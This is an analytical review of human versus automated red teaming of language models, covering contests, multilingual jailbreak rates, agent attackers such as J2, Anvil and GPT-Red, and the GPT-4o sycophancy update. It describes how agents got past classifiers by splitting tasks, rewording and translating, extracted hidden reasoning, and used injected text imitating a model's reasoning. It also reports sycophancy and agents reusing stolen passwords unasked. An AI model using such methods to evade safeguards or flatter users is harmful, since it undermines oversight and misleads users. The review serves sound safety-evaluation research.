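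In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the organizers removed only exact duplicates, so two slightly different wordings of the same attack count as two successes. They also identified universal attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios, which suggests that many of the successes had the same cause. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, which could mean either that participants kept finding new weaknesses or that they kept reusing a few reliable strategies. A running count of new attack families would have shown which was happening.

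Nasr and colleagues read some of the attacks their search produced and noticed no completely new strategy. The attacks used encodings, other languages, unusual formats and various disguises. The researchers didn't make a similar list of what people had tried, so the higher human success rate could reflect better ideas or better execution of the same ones.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the most direct evidence that automation can find what people miss. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to test the agent in its Atlas web browser, and the attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. The attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders, so this access may have mattered as much as automation. OpenAI doesn't say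 how many new strategies the attacker found, or list any that people found and the attacker missed. Without that list, readers can't tell whether the attacker could replace human testers or only add to their work.

| Study | Design | Unit counted | Who did better | Evidence on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* | Users chose whether to write scripts | Challenges solved | Users with scripts | None, since a solved challenge counts once however the user solved it |
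| Nasr and colleagues | Open contest and one search run on 29 shared scenarios | Scenarios broken at least once | People together, and narrowly the best individual | The search produced no completely new strategy, and nobody listed the human strategies for comparison |
| Wei and colleagues | Equal queries for a program and three experts | Validated vulnerabilities | The program, 47 to 12 | Six categories for the program and five for the experts |
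| Wallace and colleagues | New attacks by GPT-Red in place of contest entries | Average success rate in fixed scenarios | GPT-Red, 84% to 13% | None on distinct weaknesses |
| OpenAI on Atlas | Trained attacker alongside earlier human testing | New strategies, without a total | No overall winner | People had missed some strategies, but what the attacker missed is unknown |

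## Which failures are missing from the list being tested?

Most comparisons of people and automated attackers settle in advance which harms count, so a harm that nobody listed affects neither side's score. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that such comparisons are therefore a poor reason to replace human testers. Automation may well do better on Crucible and similar benchmarks, but that only tells us who searches a fixed list faster. The argument makes three claims:

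1. A threat model reflects the people who wrote it. Today that mostly means English, American and British law, and Western institutions.
2. A test built from a list of harms rarely finds harms that the list omits.
3. Searching the list harder doesn't make it longer. An automated attacker can find new ways to cause a listed harm, but it doesn't notice that a harm is missing.

Gaikwad uses the term *threat-model coverage gap* for the difference between the people a threat model was written to cover and the people who actually use the system.

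Failures missing from the list limit the coverage a search can achieve. If a list includes 60% of a target's failure regions, and a search reaches 90% of those and none of the rest, coverage is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Improving the search to reach 99% of the listed regions raises coverage to only 59%. Keeping the original search but extending the list to 80% of the regions raises coverage to 72%.

### Precedents in cryptography and medicine

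For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, careless deployment and exploited staff procedures. Later researchers recovered secret keys by measuring how long a device took or how much current it drew. According to Gaikwad, people with other backgrounds discovered these attacks, while decades of better automated code-breaking produced none of them.

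In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993. Manufacturers of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices showed dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

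The oximeter case complicates the argument because researchers had already documented the error in 2005 and nobody acted on it. Gaikwad takes this into account by proposing standing requirements and regular funding for outside evaluators, along the lines of the agency's 1993 guideline on including women in trials.

### An experiment in six languages

Gaikwad also ran a small experiment with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark. A translation model put them into five other languages, and Gaikwad gave the original and translated requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labeled each answer. The test took about two hours on a consumer computer.

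Gaikwad dropped 25 requests about copyright, because the model reproduced English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Those requests measured ability, not safety. The other 75 gave these results:

| Language | Unsafe answers to 50 standard requests | Unsafe answers to 25 requests with added context | Total out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
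| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The five other languages produced 35 unsafe answers in 375, or 9.3%. If language made no difference, the probability that all 35 would fall outside English is 0.0013. That calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, but they come from the same 75 requests, and a request that draws an unsafe answer in Hindi may well draw one in Bengali too. Comparing each language separately with English avoids this problem. Eight requests drew unsafe answers in Swahili but not in English, and none did the reverse, which would happen by chance once in 256 times. For Tagalog the count was five, which would still happen by chance only once in 32 times, so the measured difference is probably not luck.

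Its cause is less clear. Machine translation may have changed some requests, although counting only those where two translation systems roughly agreed changed the rates by at most 2.4 percentage points. Nobody checked the classifier, and the Yoruba rate of 24% for requests with context is based on six answers that no Yoruba speaker has read. The classifier may also have missed unsafe answers in English. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) found that Llama Guard 3 gave success rates four to five times lower than their main scorer, and their manual review suggested that it was missing many real violations.

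The groups are also small, so even with a perfect classifier, finding no unsafe answers in 75 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Results from one model are also weak evidence about others. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, attack success in the largest harm category ranged from 0.5% to 17% across seven open models. Gaikwad contrasts the 9.3% with a 79% jailbreak rate that other researchers measured on GPT-4 in 2023, and considers the drop consistent with two more years of safety training. But the two figures come from different models, so they can't establish a trend.

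The experiment's main limitation is that all 75 requests were already on HarmBench's list. The experiment supports adding languages to a threat model, but it didn't uncover a missing type of harm.

### Other evidence on language

Singhania and colleagues, at Amazon, tested language on a larger scale with an automated system called MM-ART. An attacker model writes each message in English, a translation service converts it, and the conversation continues for five turns. They used seven languages, six target models and seven harm categories. These are the average success rates for English and Japanese, without the two smallest models:

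| | After the first answer | Within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 36% |
| Japanese | 34% | 62% |

Gaikwad quotes the paper's headline figure of "up to 195%" more failures. That figure compares five turns in Japanese with one turn in English, so it combines the effects of language and number of turns. With five turns in both languages, the failure rate is about 72% higher in Japanese than in English.

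The effect of language also depends on the length of the conversation. German looked about as safe as English after one answer but was seven points worse after five, so a team that added German to a single-message test would have seen almost no difference. Singhania and colleagues also compared human and machine translations of the same opening prompts and found that success rates differed by less than five points. This makes translation errors a less likely explanation for Gaikwad's result, though the comparison didn't include Yoruba or Swahili.

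MM-ART only partly supports the argument. An automated attacker found failures in Japanese without any Japanese-speaking testers, but people had first decided to include Japanese, and the seven harm categories stayed the same throughout.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started with local knowledge instead. It drew on questions from 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. One question concerned a belief among young Nigerian smokers that youth protects them from the health risks. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for an AI assistant, and two other models wrote conversations in which the assistant followed or broke the rules. The researchers used Google Translate to put the material into African languages and kept ten of those languages. Fifteen models then judged whether the assistant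 had complied. The table gives four models' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalize both missed cases and false alarms.

| Model | Everything in English | Conversation in an African language, rules in English | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

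PolyGuard, a multilingual safety classifier, was the only one of the fifteen that didn't score worse outside English, but its English score was poor.

Gaikwad cites these drops as a reason to treat the 9.3% as a lower bound. But Abdullahi and colleagues tested models as judges of other systems' answers, so their results don't measure how often a model would answer unsafely itself. Some of the drop may also come from translation errors, since native speakers checked only 20 samples in each of four languages.

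In English, all seven general-purpose models scored above 94 on rules about African settings, so they could apply a rule once somebody had written it down. The experts contributed by identifying which situations needed a rule.

### Does it matter who does the testing?

Gaikwad also cites a Google DeepMind study, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), as evidence that testers catch the failures their own backgrounds prepare them for. In the study, 225 people held 8,360 adversarial conversations with a chatbot. When the task was to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about a demographic group, members of that group made half of the attacks and succeeded about as often as the other testers did.

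Background did affect how people judged the results. Members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken a rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its table gives 39%, which is closer to the 41% reported for each rule separately.) The difference was clear for hate speech but could have been due to chance for stereotypes. So the study supports a narrower claim than Gaikwad's, namely that background affects which failures people recognize.

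Weidinger and colleagues took conversations from three red-teaming efforts, along with conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly, and sorted them all into 20 topics.

| Source | Conversations | About advice and recommendations | About image analysis and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by users | 3,165 | 954 (30%) | 426 (13%) |
| Anthropic red teaming | 3,767 | 20 | 1 |
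| Red teaming at the hacker conference DEF CON | 3,883 | 16 | 11 |
| STAR | 3,976 | 52 | 0 |

Almost a third of user complaints were in an area that red teams had barely tested. Many of these complaints may be about answers that were unhelpful but not dangerous, and STAR's testers couldn't upload files as ordinary users can. The Anthropic and DEF CON testers had more open-ended instructions than STAR's, but they concentrated on malicious requests and personal data.

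Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 automated attacks with the same attacker model and method, varying only the instructions. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model (1.31). A low success rate may therefore reflect what the testers were told to look for.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

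On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's tests missed the problem.

The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking with each model before release, reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI went with the positive numbers over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

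No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, researchers were studying related problems, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged the behavior. But the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and a model can flatter users who have no malicious intent.

The user trial was also badly suited to finding this failure. OpenAI thinks one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well in it.

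The case supports Gaikwad's second claim but fits the proposed remedy less well. Experienced insiders sensed a problem by using the model without a checklist, but they had no test to support their impression, and an impression alone couldn't stop a release. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and said it would let concerns of this kind block a launch.

Lists that focus on attackers can leave similar gaps in tests of newer models. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, Claude Fable 5 almost never failed in several categories involving malicious users, but it failed 26% of the time when a child used it in place of a therapist and 17% of the time on emotional dependency. GPT-5.4, however, had high failure rates in many of the malicious-user categories.

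### Do incidents after release fill the gap?

Harms missing from the list can show up in use, and developers can then add them to their tests, as happened with GPT-4o within days. Incidents can also reveal failures that no test of a model alone would find. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. The harms occurred more often alongside problems of deployment, governance and misuse than alongside defects in the model, though the coders agreed only moderately on causes. In one case, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Testing the detector might have revealed its error rate, but not the lack of a human check before the police arrived.

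Gaikwad accepts that this kind of repair helps, but replies that it depends on which incidents get reported. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six steps between a harm and a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and count it as within scope. Disadvantages multiply across these steps. If one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each step and another has a 50% chance, 53% of the first kind reach the database but only 1.6% of the second, so two equally common harms would differ in the records by a factor of 34.

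The records look skewed. Of 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the entries come almost entirely from English-language media. In another repository, AIAAIC, 60% of the incidents are in three countries, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Some of that may reflect where people use AI most. Harms that build up slowly are also likely to be missing, because such databases define an incident as a single event, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out.

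But developers don't have to rely on public databases. OpenAI, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, noticed the GPT-4o problem through its own monitoring and user feedback. A complaint in Yoruba can reach a company's logs even if no newspaper prints it, though nobody may read it there. Failures that users enjoy are also hard to spot in company logs. Gaikwad's reply is strong for public records but largely untested for private ones.

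### Can a model extend the list itself?

A program with a fixed scorer can't, almost by definition, extend the list of failures being tested, because the scorer gives no credit for harms outside its categories. More flexible attackers still need people to set the goal. The attacker in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) can pursue goals it never saw in training, but someone has to name the goal and supply a way to score it.

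Other systems partly solve this problem. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used a language model to find groups of people whom a chatbot discussed more offensively than others. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, start from written principles for a model's behavior and search for whole categories of ordinary user questions that lead the model to break those principles. People write the principles but don't have to list the categories in advance.

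A general-purpose language model can go further, because a tester can show it the list and ask what is missing. Here the comparison with cryptography breaks down. Code-breaking programs knew nothing about banks or their staff, whereas a language model has read about smoking in Nigeria, cash-machine fraud and pulse oximeters. Nothing confines it to the list except its instructions, so Gaikwad's third claim doesn't hold as a general statement about automation. (The same goes for attackers that reason about their targets.)

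It might still hold in practice. A model can easily produce 200 plausible harms, but someone has to work out which are real. A model trained mostly on English text may also overlook the same things as English-speaking developers. *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark developed with outside participants, includes among its harms advice that encourages people to hide a disability. A model might suggest this harm if asked, but it might rank it 150th. In *UbuntuGuard*, GPT-5 wrote the rules but the experts supplied the questions, and Abdullahi and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-5 could have thought of them on its own.

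Good lists may not miss much. For *Safety Nudges* (2026), three people applied a list of chatbot problems to 100 real conversations. They recorded 111 problems and had to label only four of them "other." This suggests that the list covered most of the problems the reviewers could recognize within a single conversation, but it can't reveal any they didn't recognize.

### Scoring search and list expansion separately

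Gaikwad proposes two scores in place of one. The first measures how efficiently an attacker searches a stated threat model, and the second how quickly testers find types of harm that nobody had cataloged. Under this proposal, benchmarks would also state which languages, jurisdictions and settings they leave out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly rates developers separately on finding unknown risks. One developer's framework scored 7%, mainly because its red teaming stayed within predetermined categories.

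The second score would need safeguards, because a team could raise it by splitting one harm into ten or by listing harms that never happen. Most of this would stop if a new entry counted only after someone had produced the failure in a real system and independent reviewers had agreed that it was distinct and serious.

Gaikwad names three results that would count against the argument:

- An automated attacker confined to an English-centered list finds local harms as often as evaluators from those places do.
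- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and jurisdictions.
- Incident reporting takes in harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English.

The six-language experiment is a first test of the second result, but only for harms already on a list. The first result is an odd standard because it requires the attacker to stay within the list, while the dispute is about what happens when the attacker is free to go beyond it.

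A fairer test would give the same English list and the same budget to a capable model and to evaluators in, say, Malawi. Each side would propose missing harms and try to produce them in a target system. Local judges who didn't know which side had proposed a harm would decide whether it was real. If the model found most of what the evaluators found, the case for outside evaluators would rest on their ability to judge harms rather than discover them. If the two sides' findings barely overlapped, developers would need both the model and the evaluators. The test would have to use harms that nobody had written about before the model's training ended. Sycophancy, for example, would no longer work because text about it was available when current models were trained.

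## Can capable models do the reasoning themselves?

People still have to judge whether a harm that a model proposes is real. Finding ways past a safeguard is easier to delegate to a model, because a scorer can check every attempt. Some developers now give this work to agent attackers, language models that run tests, keep notes on the results and decide what to try next.

A search loop mostly stores its best attacks and their scores, while an agent can also learn from a refusal. For example, the hardware store's assistant wouldn't explain how to kill moss. A search loop would record a zero and try another variation. An agent could note that either the topic or the word "kill" might have caused the refusal, then ask about moss again without using that word. If the assistant answers, the agent can use that finding in every later conversation.

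| | Search loop | Agent attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory** | Best attacks so far, with their scores | Failed attempts too, with notes on why they may have failed |
| **Use of a refusal** | Lowers the score of one attack | Helps choose between explanations |
| **Long conversations** | Often rewards each message separately | Can plan an opening that pays off several turns later |
| **Extra computing power** | More variations | Parallel copies that can follow different ideas |

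An agent's notes can be wrong. Language models readily produce a plausible explanation for any failure, but the explanation is useful only if it predicts what the target will do next.

### Strategies from people, attacks from a model

*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes J2, an early agent attacker from Scale AI. Commercial models often refused to help attack other models, so an experienced red teamer first persuaded one to help. The same conversation then worked unchanged on other companies' models.

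People also wrote J2's nine strategies, such as hiding a request in fiction or in technical material. (One of the nine simply told J2 to pick its own approach.) For each forbidden request, J2 took one strategy and repeated this cycle up to ten times:

1. J2 plans an attack that follows the strategy.
2. It holds a conversation of several turns with the target.
3. A separate model judges whether the attack worked.
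4. J2 reviews the attempt, then plans the next one with all its earlier failures on that strategy in view.

After ten failures, the program cleared these attempts from J2's memory and gave it the next strategy, so J2 couldn't use what it had learned from them. When the researchers gave J2 the whole list of strategies and let it choose, it did worse.

The table shows the share of HarmBench requests on which each attacker succeeded. J2 attempted 200 requests, and the random search covered 159 of them.

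| Attacker | Against GPT-4o | Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| J2 running on Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93% | 24% |
| J2 running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 14.5% |
| At least one of the two | 98.5% | 29.5% |
| Best-of-N random changes | 89% | 78% |

Against GPT-4o, J2 came close to the 98% success rate of human red teamers. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, random changes to the text worked more than three times as often as J2's planned attacks, though the random search had a much bigger budget. It could make up to 10,000 attempts per request, while J2 could send at most 270 messages when it ran on Gemini and 540 when it ran on Claude. Still, J2's result shows how badly a reasoning attacker can do when its strategies don't suit the target.

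J2 also had problems that a simple script doesn't. In longer conversations it drifted from its goal. When it judged its own attempts, it often counted alarming but harmless answers as successes, so the researchers used the separate judge.

### Anthropic's Anvil

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in an update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that an automated system had done better than the company's biology bug bounties. A fuller account, which 智东西 reported in detail, followed in November. The system, Anvil, runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, each adapting its attack to the target's answers over many turns. Researchers can suggest starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several messages or using another language, but Claude plans the attacks.

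Anthropic built Anvil mainly because the company may have only hours or days to test a model before release, while attackers can spend months on it afterward.

The biology test used the same eight questions as bounties that ran between April 20 and September 11, 2026. Each question was paired with three generations of production classifiers, for 24 pairs in total. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. The testers in the 430-hour bounty found one high-severity jailbreak and weaker ones for three other questions.

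These 24 results aren't independent, since a jailbreak that beats one generation of classifier may beat the next. But Anvil did at least as well on all eight questions, which is hard to attribute to luck. Its attacks were also more severe on average for the same number of requests, so request volume doesn't fully explain its advantage. Anthropic compared three universal jailbreaks from Anvil with the two best human candidates, and Anvil's were more severe on average and in the worst case.

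Differences in access may explain part of the gap. Anvil has tools for probing a classifier's scores. If the bounty testers could see only whether a message was blocked, they had less information to reason from, as a real attacker would.

### Making a guarded model carry out an attack

In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the target model had to complete an attack in a simulated environment without triggering its classifiers. Outside experts and Anvil worked on the same six tasks with four guarded models, for a total of 24 task-model pairs.

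| | Outside experts | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs attempted | 22 | 24 |
| Pairs broken, by the experts' own count | 11 | – |
| Pairs broken under Anthropic's strict definition | 2 | 24 |

Anvil took between half an hour and 3.5 hours to first break each pair. Anthropic's definition requires the guarded model to carry out every step. Nine of the experts' results did not qualify because the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. This rule is fair for measuring one model's safeguards, but real attackers can also combine models, so the nine results may point to a weakness that the test's threat model leaves out.

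On a larger set of 124 tasks, Anvil completed 118, while Anthropic's best earlier system completed 75 on a similar budget. The earlier system could already back out of a conversation that was going badly, but it lacked Anvil's tools for probing classifier scores and exploring complex strategies.

Safeguards made these attacks take more messages but did not stop them. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages on an unguarded model and 1,000 to 10,000 on a guarded one, and the largest increase was 28-fold. On the hardest set of tasks, which involved old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task.

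Anvil mostly broke a task into parts that looked harmless, or reworded and translated one request until a version got past the classifier. More than 84% of its sessions contained at least five of these rewording attempts in a row, so much of what the agent does is small-scale brute force. Claude chooses the next subtask by reasoning, and repeated variation gets it past the classifier. This combination makes sense when the attacker can see the classifier's scores, because simple search works well with that feedback.

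### How much faster was Anvil?

Anthropic's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company hides some of it from users. In a third test, experts and Anvil tried to get models to reveal the hidden reasoning.

| | Experts | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Requests before the first substantial leak | about 102,200 | 435 |
| Requests in the whole exercise | about 2.04 million | about 132,000 |

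The experts took more than 27 hours to get their first leak. They averaged roughly one request a second, so they must have been using scripts. The test therefore compares an agent with people who had automated much of their work.

Anvil needed 1/235 as many requests, but that ratio depends on just two events, the first find on each side. Suppose each side makes finds at a constant rate per request. If R is the observed ratio, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from

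R/39 to 39R,

or from about 6 to about 9,000. Anvil was almost certainly faster, but nobody should read much into the exact number.

The stronger evidence is that Anvil went on to succeed on at least 38 of the 76 tasks by the time it had sent 102,200 requests. The worst leaks were about equally serious on both sides, so Anvil's advantages here were speed and the number of tasks it could break.

Anthropic also used Anvil to measure successive versions of the classifier that protects this hidden reasoning.

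| Measure | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions got a substantial leak, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| The same measure, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success of extraction attempts in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| The same measure, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The problem is almost solved for stored attacks, where the miss rate fell by a factor of nearly 80, but an attacker that adapts needs only about three times as many requests as before. Figures from real traffic suggest that the updates also helped against actual users, though Anthropic made other improvements over the same period and doesn't credit Anvil with the whole drop.

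For quicker checks, Anthropic keeps a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that has worked before. With the library, an evaluation takes three hours instead of about a day and still ranks the classifier versions in the same order. The library can't reveal much about strategies nobody has found yet.

### The 18 strategies that only people used

Anvil's lead looks different when strategies are compared. Anthropic's researchers sampled attacks by people and by Anvil, then had Claude describe the methods and sort them into 54 clusters.

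| Who used the strategy | Number of clusters | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil's average was higher in 21 |
| People only | 18 | 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | 0.65 |

Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than people did, but it used only 36 of the 54 strategies (67%), while people used 48 (89%). A developer that replaced its human testers because of the 23 wins would miss a third of the known strategies unless it gave them to Anvil as starting points.

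The median score of 0.38 suggests that many of the 18 strategies were weak, so missing them may matter little. But half of them scored at least 0.38, and the median doesn't show how good the best one was. The scores also reflect both how good a strategy was and how well someone carried it out. Anvil usually scored higher than people when both used the same strategy, so some of the 18 might score higher if Anvil tried them. Anthropic could check this by giving Anvil all 18 as starting strategies and running the test again.

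Sampling may also account for some of the difference. If Anvil uses a strategy in one of every 200 sessions, a random sample of 100 sessions will miss it about 61% of the time, so some of the 18 strategies could be in Anvil's full logs. Some of the six strategies that seemed unique to Anvil could also have been missed elsewhere.

Another difficulty is that Claude both sorted the attacks and powers Anvil. The number of human-only strategies comes out too low if Claude puts two different human ideas in one cluster because both resemble something familiar, and too high if it splits one idea because people worded it in unusual ways. The number also depends on how broad the clusters are. With 10 clusters instead of 54, nearly all would probably be shared. It would be worth having people, or a model from another company, sort the same attacks again without knowing who wrote them, especially since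 the overlap between two lists can also be used to estimate how many strategies both sides missed.

### Training a model to attack

Anvil is a general-purpose model with tools for attacking. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-Red specifically as an attacker, using self-play, in which attacker and defender models learn at the same time.

Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they couldn't earn it just by refusing to do anything.

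OpenAI argues that as the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more diverse attacks. There is good evidence that the attacks became stronger, since by the end of training GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. Whether they became more diverse is less certain, because Tava's attackers became less varied even though their defender was learning too. OpenAI's outcome may well have been different, since it used many scenarios and a varied group of defenders, while Tava used one small defender. But OpenAI's announcement gives only success rates, with no measure of variety.

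Special training gave GPT-Red an advantage over a capable general model. In ten data-theft scenarios it hadn't trained on, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with attack instructions and used fewer tokens. It also planned beyond a single exchange when it attacked the vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first practiced on a simulation, where it could watch which tools the agent used. It then attacked the real machine's agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and canceled another customer's order.

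An early version of GPT-Red found what OpenAI calls a novel class of attack, in which injected text imitates the target's own reasoning. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. This is some of the better evidence that an automated attacker can come up with new ideas. But prompt injections have long used text that poses as something trustworthy, so whether this is a new class depends on how narrowly you define a class. *Claudini* (2026) reports that automated research by a language model discovered state-of-the-art attack algorithms. Their novelty is also uncertain, because an algorithm can set a record by recombining known methods.

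OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The attacks that imitate reasoning work less than 10% of the time. OpenAI also checked that the model hadn't become safer just by refusing more or becoming less capable. But the 0.05% figure measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training examples. Testing with an attacker that had no part in the training, such as a human team or another company's agent, would better show how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

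### Do stronger models make stronger attackers?

Capable models can usually do the reasoning themselves. According to 智东西, Anthropic found that Anvil generally broke through safeguards more often when it ran on a more capable Claude model. Kritz and colleagues compared five models as attackers on 50 requests, with GPT-4o as the target. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, succeeded on no more than 20% of the requests, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on almost all of them.

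The other two models in that comparison did badly for reasons that had little to do with general ability. GPT-4o complied but wrote poor attacks, perhaps because the instructions didn't suit it. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept refusing, sometimes right after it had agreed to continue. An attacker model has to comply with the task as well as be capable of it, and models that are good at other tasks aren't always good at attacking.

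If attackers improve with each new model, a safety result goes out of date even when the target stays the same. A classifier that holds off half of today's Anvil sessions for 9,003 requests may fail much sooner against next year's. Developers would have to repeat old tests with new attackers to find out.

### A hundred runs of the same attacker

An agent can also get different results from one run to the next. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) measured this by having four models attack the same server setup 100 times each, with the same instructions and 25 steps per run. The target was ordinary software with three deliberately weak services, so the success rates don't carry over to attacks on AI models, but the study shows how unreliable a single run can be.

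| Attacker | Runs that broke into all three services | Main problem in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Gave up at the start (8 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | An outage at Anthropic cut the run short (39) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | Ran out of steps (23) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | Declared the job finished too early (52) |

The figure for Claude is misleading because Claude broke into all three services in every run that the outage didn't interrupt. Erdem counted the interruptions as safety refusals in an earlier draft, then corrected this after going through the complete logs. Without that check, the study would have reported that Claude often refused to carry out attacks, although none of the four models persisted in refusing.

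A single run of GPT-4o-mini had a 44% chance of missing at least one of the three weak services. To have a 95% chance that at least one run breaks into all three, a tester would need two runs of Gemini, four of GPT-4o-mini or 11 of Qwen.

Repetition helps much less when a model usually overlooks something. Gemini read a file of login details in only 2% of its runs, while Qwen, the least successful attacker overall, read it in 60%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the file read at least once, a tester would need 149 runs of Gemini but only four of Qwen. Adding a second, weaker attacker can therefore reveal more than adding a hundred runs of the first.

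GPT-4o-mini had the most varied attacks, with 98 different sequences of attack stages in 100 runs. Gemini had 48 but succeeded much more often, so variety did not make an attacker successful. (Claude's variety isn't comparable because it ran with a setting that makes outputs more random.) In other studies, attackers with high success rates did not necessarily use varied attacks.

In the same study, Qwen took a password from one service and tried it on another in 57% of its runs, without being told to. GPT-4o-mini reused passwords in 49% of its runs, and Claude and Gemini never did. Memory alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Qwen could see its whole conversation while GPT-4o-mini, like Claude and Gemini, saw only the last five or so exchanges. The order of attack may explain more. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually attacked the service with the stored passwords first, so they already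 had one to try on the next.

### Blind spots that an attacker shares with its target

Running parallel copies of one model makes a tester less likely to miss a failure by chance, but the copies all tend to miss the same things. The problem could be worse when the attacker and target are related models. Suppose the attacker, target and scorer were all trained on texts that wrongly say a certain dose of a painkiller is safe for toddlers. The target recommends the dose, the scorer accepts the answer, and nothing prompts the attacker to test it. Even a thousand copies of the attacker would miss the failure, though a pharmacist might spot it at once.

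J2's results suggest that models are no worse at attacking their own kind, at least for two models from 2024 and for harms that were already on a list. J2 did 9.5 percentage points better running on Gemini than on Claude, both when the target was Gemini 1.5 Pro and when it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If models were worse at attacking themselves, Gemini's lead should have been smaller against Gemini. This rough check doesn't cover the painkiller case, in which the scorer is wrong too.

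Using a second model helped. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, J2 succeeded on 48 of the 200 requests when it ran on Gemini and on 29 when it ran on Claude. Together, the two versions succeeded on 59, so Claude added 11 that Gemini had missed. A second run of Gemini might have found some of those 11 too, so they can't all count as evidence that the two models have different abilities.

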